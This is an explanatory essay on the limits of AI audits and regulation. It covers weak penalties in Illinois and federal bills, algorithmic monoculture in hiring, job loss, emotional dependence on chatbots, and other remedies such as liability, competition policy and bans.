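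**A bad audit result may have no consequence.** Illinois can fine a developer for failing to have an audit, but the law sets no penalty for an unfavourable report and does not require the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations. The report could help the state's attorney general show that the developer broke its own framework, which is an offence, but the attorney general would have to decide to sue, perhaps after reading only a redacted copy.

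The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap between ordinary failings and emergencies. Very large developers must describe how they will respond to an IVO's criticism, but the bill does not directly penalise developers for having inadequate safeguards. Officials could write regulations that require corrections in some cases, and could suspend a model if the danger was imminent. A serious but less urgent problem might lead only to another critical report six months later.

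The fines also vary widely in size. For a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum Illinois fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue. The EU could fine the same company $300 million under the AI Act. The FRONTIER Act's $1 million fine applies to each day a violation continues, so a developer that refused an audit for a year could owe $365 million.

### The case for flexible rules

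Supporters of flexible laws reply that legislators cannot write good technical criteria for a technology that changes this quickly. If a 2024 law had required a particular score on SWE-bench Verified, companies would still have to report it, even though OpenAI now considers the benchmark contaminated. A fixed test would also give developers a target to train for.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that Marta Ziosi co-wrote with Scott Singer and others, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. The report recommends that companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. It presents California's SB 53 as a first step that will help legislators write better laws.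 Two contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, which benefit from flexible rules, but this does not affect whether the argument is sound.

Published frameworks let outsiders compare what developers promise. If four developers promise to test for a risk and a fifth does not, the fifth will have to explain why. SB 315 also bans materially false statements about how a company follows its framework, so a promise in a framework has more legal force than one in a blog post. If an auditor finds that a company skipped its own tests, that finding is important even if nobody has agreed on the ideal test.

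The argument is strongest for technical criteria, such as which benchmark to use or how many prompts to run, and much weaker for the other problems. Better models will not make obsolete a ban on auditing one's own consulting work, a deadline for the report, a right for officials to read the unredacted version, or a duty to fix serious faults. Legislators could write these rules into law now and let a public body revise the technical criteria every year. The FRONTIER Act would do some of this for safety frameworks by having a federal official set minimum requirements and review them annually.

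## Social harms that fixing a model does not remove

Even if legislators closed every gap in these laws, a language model that passed a perfect audit could still contribute to harm. Repairing the model may not help if the harm depends on the setting where people use it, or arises only when many people or companies use the same model. Other harms involve political disagreements about who should benefit from the technology or decide how people use it.

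Some harms depend on the setting in which a model's output is used. A polite, model-written email asking employees to confirm their bank details saves somebody ten minutes when the payroll department sends it, but it is fraud when a thief sends the same words with a link to a fake website. Harm can also arise in aggregate, because ten employers who use the same model for hiring may all reject the same person even if none of them discriminates against her. Other harms raise political questions. A model that translates well may put translators out of work, and people disagree about what society owes them.

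### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* that the malicious part of a fraudulent email is usually the link or attachment, which a model asked to write the email is not given. A model that refused every such request would refuse a great deal of ordinary office work. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely more on defences outside the model, such as filters that check incoming email.

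*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly concludes that existing safety benchmarks cannot support a claim that a product is safe in use, because they cover only a few predefined behaviours of isolated models.

Developers can still reduce some risks in the model itself. If a model has memorised somebody's telephone number from its training data, it could reveal the number in any product built on it, and removing the number from the model would protect the person in all of them. This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which is strongest for misuse that looks like a normal request and weaker for outputs that are harmful almost wherever they appear.

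Changing the model can also cause harm in other settings. Mökander and colleagues note that training a model to avoid toxic language may suppress text written by or about marginalised groups. An auditor could ask how much a harm would fall if the developer changed the model and everything else stayed the same. Such a change would remove nearly all of the harm from the leaked telephone number, but probably very little of the harm from the fraudulent email.

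### Ten employers and one model

Suppose a screening model rejects 30% of applicants, and someone applies to ten employers. If each employer uses a different model and the ten decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is:

0.3^10 ≈ 0.000006, or about 6 in a million

If ten employers each reject 30% of applicants independently, an applicant has far less than a 1% chance of being rejected by all ten. If all ten use the same model and give it the same information, the chance is 30%. Each employer's auditor sees a 30% rejection rate in both cases. If the model also rejects men and women equally often, every employer could publish a bias audit of the kind New York City requires that shows no disparity between the sexes.

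Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of identical plants. Real employers fall between the two extremes. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, using records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants by how they play online games. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, which usually means that no human considers the application. The models turned down 41.8% of applications on average. If applicants had been rejected independently for each position at that rate, only about 0.02% of those who applied for ten would have been rejected for all ten.

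People who keep failing have more reason to keep applying, which may have raised the 4% figure. The researchers also ran a simulation that avoids this problem, in which pymetrics scored 939 randomly chosen applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52 models. But when the researchers limited applicants to a more realistic range of jobs, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

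A further check reanalysed data from an experiment in which other researchers had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Those companies probably did not share one screening system, and the share of applicants rejected by every company they applied to was close to what would be expected if each company decided independently.

The pymetrics records also contain a real example of pooled figures hiding bias. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio is 0.90, well above 0.8, the level below which a ratio is usually treated as a warning. Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, which received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. The analysis covers only the minority of applicants who stated their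 race.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) had ten open language models repeatedly choose between two invented applicants for the same job. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked her less than half the time. If each model's preference were an independent coin toss, about 1% of applicants would be excluded. The models excluded 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after it.

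Most of the increase occurred because post-training made the models better at matching qualifications to jobs, so they agreed more often about who was the stronger candidate. But post-training also lowered older applicants' chances in eight of the ten models. Afterward, the models excluded 20.1% of the older applicants (aged 45 to 58) and 14.5% of the younger ones (22 to 35).

Bone and colleagues traced the age bias in one family of models to the stage when developers train on chosen examples, so a developer might be able to reduce it there. The same stage brought the largest improvement in matching people to jobs. Even if a developer removed the age bias, the models would still reject mostly the same people as each other.

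Firms that use language models from different suppliers may still reject many of the same applicants. In a simulation from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), 20 firms each picked a language model at random and considered only the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants were in no firm's top quarter, compared with about 0.3% if the firms' preferences had been random. The simulation did not account for the possibility that some of the excluded applicants were unsuitable.

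In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object that such calculations usually ignore the number of jobs. The example with ten employers assumes that an employer would leave a job empty rather than hire someone the model rejects. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm, because firms that share a ranking can hire successive candidates from it. Hedden and Raghavan add that a shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect, because hiring outcomes follow from a single ranking.

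Their argument is a good reason not to read the 30% as a forecast of unemployment, but it is less reassuring about who goes without work and for how long. When new jobs appear every month, a shared ranking could leave the same people at the bottom each time, while ten different rankings would give them more chances. If the shared ranking also placed older people lower, they would bear more of the harm.

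Settling this requires comparing decisions across employers, which an audit of a single employer cannot do. Bone and colleagues want regulators to run standardised bias audits that measure how closely different firms' decisions agree. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that government agencies track how many employers depend on the same supplier, and that legislators consider requiring suppliers to give researchers access to their data.

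### Job loss from a model that works well

An auditor has no fault to report in a translation model that works well, so Mökander and colleagues leave the job losses it causes to social and political reform. The main objection is that people choose whether AI replaces workers or assists them. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that technologists, businesses and policymakers have too much incentive to automate people's work instead of extending what people can do.

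The retailer with the customer-service assistant faces this choice. Suppose its ten employees each answer 50 enquiries a day. If the assistant answers four in five enquiries by itself, the retailer needs only two employees. The retailer could instead have the assistant draft replies for employees to check, which might let each of them handle 75 enquiries a day. It would then need seven employees, or all ten if better service brought in 50% more enquiries. The model and its truthfulness score could be the same in both designs.

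The objection is therefore right that a model's abilities do not determine how many jobs disappear. But the retailer chooses the product's design, and an audit of the model would not reveal that choice. An auditor of the finished product could report the design and how many people the retailer expects to dismiss. The auditor could not pass or fail the product on job losses, however, because there is no agreed standard for how many jobs a shop should keep. To this extent, Mökander and colleagues' argument still holds.

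Evidence from programming suggests that gains on individual tasks are also a poor guide to the wider effect. In a 2026 study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that coding activity rose far more than software releases, possibly because people still have to decide what to build and check the code before they release it. This finding is about output, so it does not show whether firms will hire fewer programmers.

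A count of the layoffs that companies attribute to AI leaves out people they decided not to hire because of AI, and it may include layoffs they would have made anyway.

AI may also create jobs, for example in building data centres, but these do not help a graphic designer who has lost her job and cannot easily become an electrician. The overall effect on jobs can look harmless even when particular people suffer large losses, and improving the model would not compensate them.

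Tests of a model's abilities can still help governments prepare. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) suggests using them as an early warning of which jobs AI is likely to automate. Given the programming results, they would probably be better at identifying which tasks will change than at predicting the number of jobs.

### Evaluating effects on people and society

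*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposes evaluating AI at three layers, each including more context than the last, and uses misinformation as an example.

| Layer | Question about misinformation | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Does the system produce false statements? | Benchmarks and red-teaming |
| Human interaction | Do people believe the statements and act on them? | Experiments with users, and observation of real use |
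| Systemic impact | Does the system damage public knowledge or trust in the media? | Surveys, economic and social data, and forecasts |

A model could produce many false statements without misleading many people, if its users check what they read. It could also change what a whole population believes while misleading each user too slightly for an experiment to detect. Similarly, Weidinger and colleagues place algorithmic monoculture at the systemic layer because it cannot appear until many people use the same system. Evaluators can work on all three layers at the same time.

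The three layers differ from Mökander and colleagues' three audits, which separate the developer, the model and the product. An auditor may need evidence from every layer to audit a product properly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a 2024 report, suggests that outside auditors are well placed to test capabilities, while product developers are well placed to study how people interact with a product before release. It proposes that public bodies with specialist knowledge that AI developers lack study systemic effects.

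Most evaluations cover only the capability layer. Weidinger's team at Google DeepMind collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that it knew of in October 2023 and found that 85.6% concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact (Google DeepMind, 2023). A follow-up paper, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), again found that most evaluations focused on the model and left out its context.

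A newer count, in *Whose Safety?* (2026), gives even lower figures, though it covers research papers instead of evaluations. Of 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025, 93.8% relied on automated metrics, about 1% studied people, 0.8% used evidence from systems in use and 0.4% audited a system. The last three figures are low partly because researchers often publish such work as "ethics" rather than "safety". Among 77 papers that name Black or African-diaspora communities, 21% drew on participants and 19% on systems in use. An auditor who reads only the safety literature will therefore miss much of the evidence about people.

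Developers report little about social effects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. The team scored how much detail each gave on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, from 0 to 3. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The gap probably exaggerates the difference in effort, because the team found many of the outside studies by searching for these topics. The scores also measure the detail in a report, not the quality of the evaluation.

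Some of the missing information is available only to developers. Only 8% of their reports mentioned the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content, which outsiders can hardly discover. Reporting on environmental impacts has fallen since 2023, so a lack of methods can't be the only reason for the gap. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that companies often run such evaluations only if they help sales, affect business results or are required by regulators.

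Even this review left out effects on employment and inequality, because they depend on how people use a model. Existing tests of social harm can also be narrow. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) analysed 194,955 benchmark questions and found that one benchmark, BBQ, accounted for 96.4% of the evaluation of bias. A flaw in BBQ would therefore affect nearly all of that evaluation.

### Emotional dependence and self-harm

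It is harder to decide whether an audit should cover emotional dependence. Suppose a lonely man talks to a chatbot for five hours every evening. Each reply is kind and accurate, but after six months he has stopped seeing his friends. An auditor who graded random replies would find nothing wrong. The developer still has some influence over the outcome, because it decides whether the chatbot claims to miss him or encourages him to see them.

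Brundage and colleagues would include such harms in audits of leading developers. They list addiction to AI and facilitation of self-harm under "emergent social phenomena", one of four categories of risk. Auditors would check a developer's claims about these risks and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

The two examples need different tests. A chatbot can encourage self-harm in a single conversation, so an auditor can pose as a person in distress and see whether the chatbot offers help or makes things worse. Dependence develops over time, but *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) found few tests with more than one exchange, and most of those simulated a hostile user instead of ordinary use.

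Newer tests fill part of this gap. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) tested ten leading models in 48,540 simulated conversations and scored their behavior on measures including emotional dependence and autonomy. An auditor could use it to compare how strongly two models encourage users to rely on them. But because the users are simulated, the test cannot show how many people become dependent.

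Studies of real users can come closer to measuring social harms. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang and colleagues automatically analysed more than three million conversations, surveyed over 4,000 users and ran a 28-day trial with nearly 1,000 people. Very heavy users reported more signs of dependence, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. In the trial, the researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation, but not to different amounts of use. Heavy use may therefore have made people dependent, or people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more.

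A trial can establish causes, but if a harm affects one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 people has only about a 10% chance of including anyone affected. In a product with 50 million users, the same harm would affect 5,000 people, and usage data could reveal them if someone linked each person's conversations over time. The company holds the data, and the conversations are very private, so outsiders will probably need its cooperation or a law that gives them access under strict conditions.

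It therefore seems reasonable to include emotional dependence in audits, but to limit what the auditor certifies. An auditor can judge whether the chatbot discourages people from leaving, and whether the company looks for signs of trouble and responds to them. Public health researchers should be the ones to study whether chatbots have made millions of people lonelier.

### What can act instead of an audit

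Other institutions can deal with harms that an audit of one company misses or has no power to prevent.

| Remedy | Harm it suits best | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Labour policy | Job loss | Somebody has to pay for it, and nobody knows how fast jobs will change |
| Competition policy | Dependence on a single supplier | Models from different suppliers may reject the same people |
| Liability | Injury to an identifiable person | The victim has to prove the cause, and the harm has already happened |
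| Population monitoring | Small or rare harms spread over many people | Privacy, and access to companies' data |
| Public deliberation | Disputes over who should gain or decide | It takes time, and the government may ignore the result |
| Bans | Uses that are unacceptable even when they work | A broad ban may also stop harmless uses |

Labour policy can help people who lose their jobs, whatever the cause. Governments can pay for retraining, support people between jobs, or require employers to consult staff before automating their work. A translator would not need to prove that a particular model caused her job loss, which would often be impossible.

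**Competition policy** could limit how many employers rely on one supplier. Bommasani and colleagues also worry that competing employers who pool their data with one hiring company may compete less for workers, even without agreeing to hold down wages. Breaking up a dominant supplier would address this better than it would address shared rejections, since language models from different companies also tend to agree. Bone and colleagues suggest that firms train models on their own examples instead of the same public datasets.

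Liability works best when there is a clear victim. If a chatbot encourages someone to harm himself, his family can sue its maker and may obtain records that no auditor has seen. An applicant rejected by ten employers has a much weaker case, because each employer may have treated her the same as every other applicant.

**Population monitoring** could detect harms that no single user or employer would notice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes monitoring based on how companies build models into products, how people use those products, and records of incidents and wider effects. The European code of practice for general-purpose models already requires monitoring after release.

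The third source is the weakest. Researchers interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said that incident databases give some warning of risks, but that evidence from people about harm at scale, or about which remedies work, is still lacking. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) goes further and says that data on impacts do not exist. This is slightly too strong, since the pymetrics records follow the same people across employers, though even those records don't include who finally got a job.

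**Public deliberation** suits questions that better evidence cannot settle. A city might ask a panel of randomly chosen residents whether its welfare office should use a model to decide whom to investigate for fraud. Experts could tell them how often the model is wrong, but the residents would still have to weigh the money saved against the distress of innocent people. As with conflicting definitions of fairness, an auditor has no special right to make that choice for them.

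**Bans** are appropriate when a use would be wrong even if the technology worked perfectly. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned even accurate AI from inferring people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Mökander and colleagues would likewise keep unlawful or unethical applications off the market, however well the model performs.

### Do audits make bad systems look acceptable?

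Some critics argue that audits lend legitimacy to systems that nobody should build. Auditors often take a product's purpose for granted and check only how well or how fairly it works. The company can then cite a favourable report when someone asks whether the product should exist. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* warns of a similar problem with benchmarks, whose easily understood scores can satisfy many parties while leaving out "what matters most to affected communities".

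The history of pymetrics gives this charge some support. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact on any group. The later study of real applications found adverse impact in many positions. Both findings could be correct, since the earlier one concerned the training of a few models. But an employer who had read only the earlier study would have had little reason to investigate further.

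Measuring group differences doesn't show whether employers should choose staff by how they play games, because a screening tool could treat every group equally and still reject people for no good reason. Other researchers have questioned whether the games predict success at work, and Bommasani and colleagues had no data to check this.

Mökander and colleagues propose that the auditor of a product first ask whether its purpose is lawful and ethical, and that the company be required to redesign or withdraw the product if its effects on people are unacceptable. This would answer the objection that fixing a model leaves some social harms in place, if auditors could enforce it. But few auditors have the power to take a product off the market, and a company with a dubious product can usually hire an auditor who will examine something narrower.

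Refusing to audit would not remove these products either, and the public would often know less about them. The evidence against pymetrics' models came from the company's own records, which it had shared voluntarily without any right to veto the results. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings may discourage other companies from doing the same, which is one reason they want a legal right of access.

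The charge is most serious when a certificate serves as permission to use a system whose purpose is in dispute. A public body should then decide whether to allow the use before an auditor checks how well the system works. Few people object to the purpose of the shop's assistant, so auditing it carries little risk of this kind. For software that rates employees by their facial expressions, an auditor could find equal error rates for every group, but that would not address the objection that no employer should use it.
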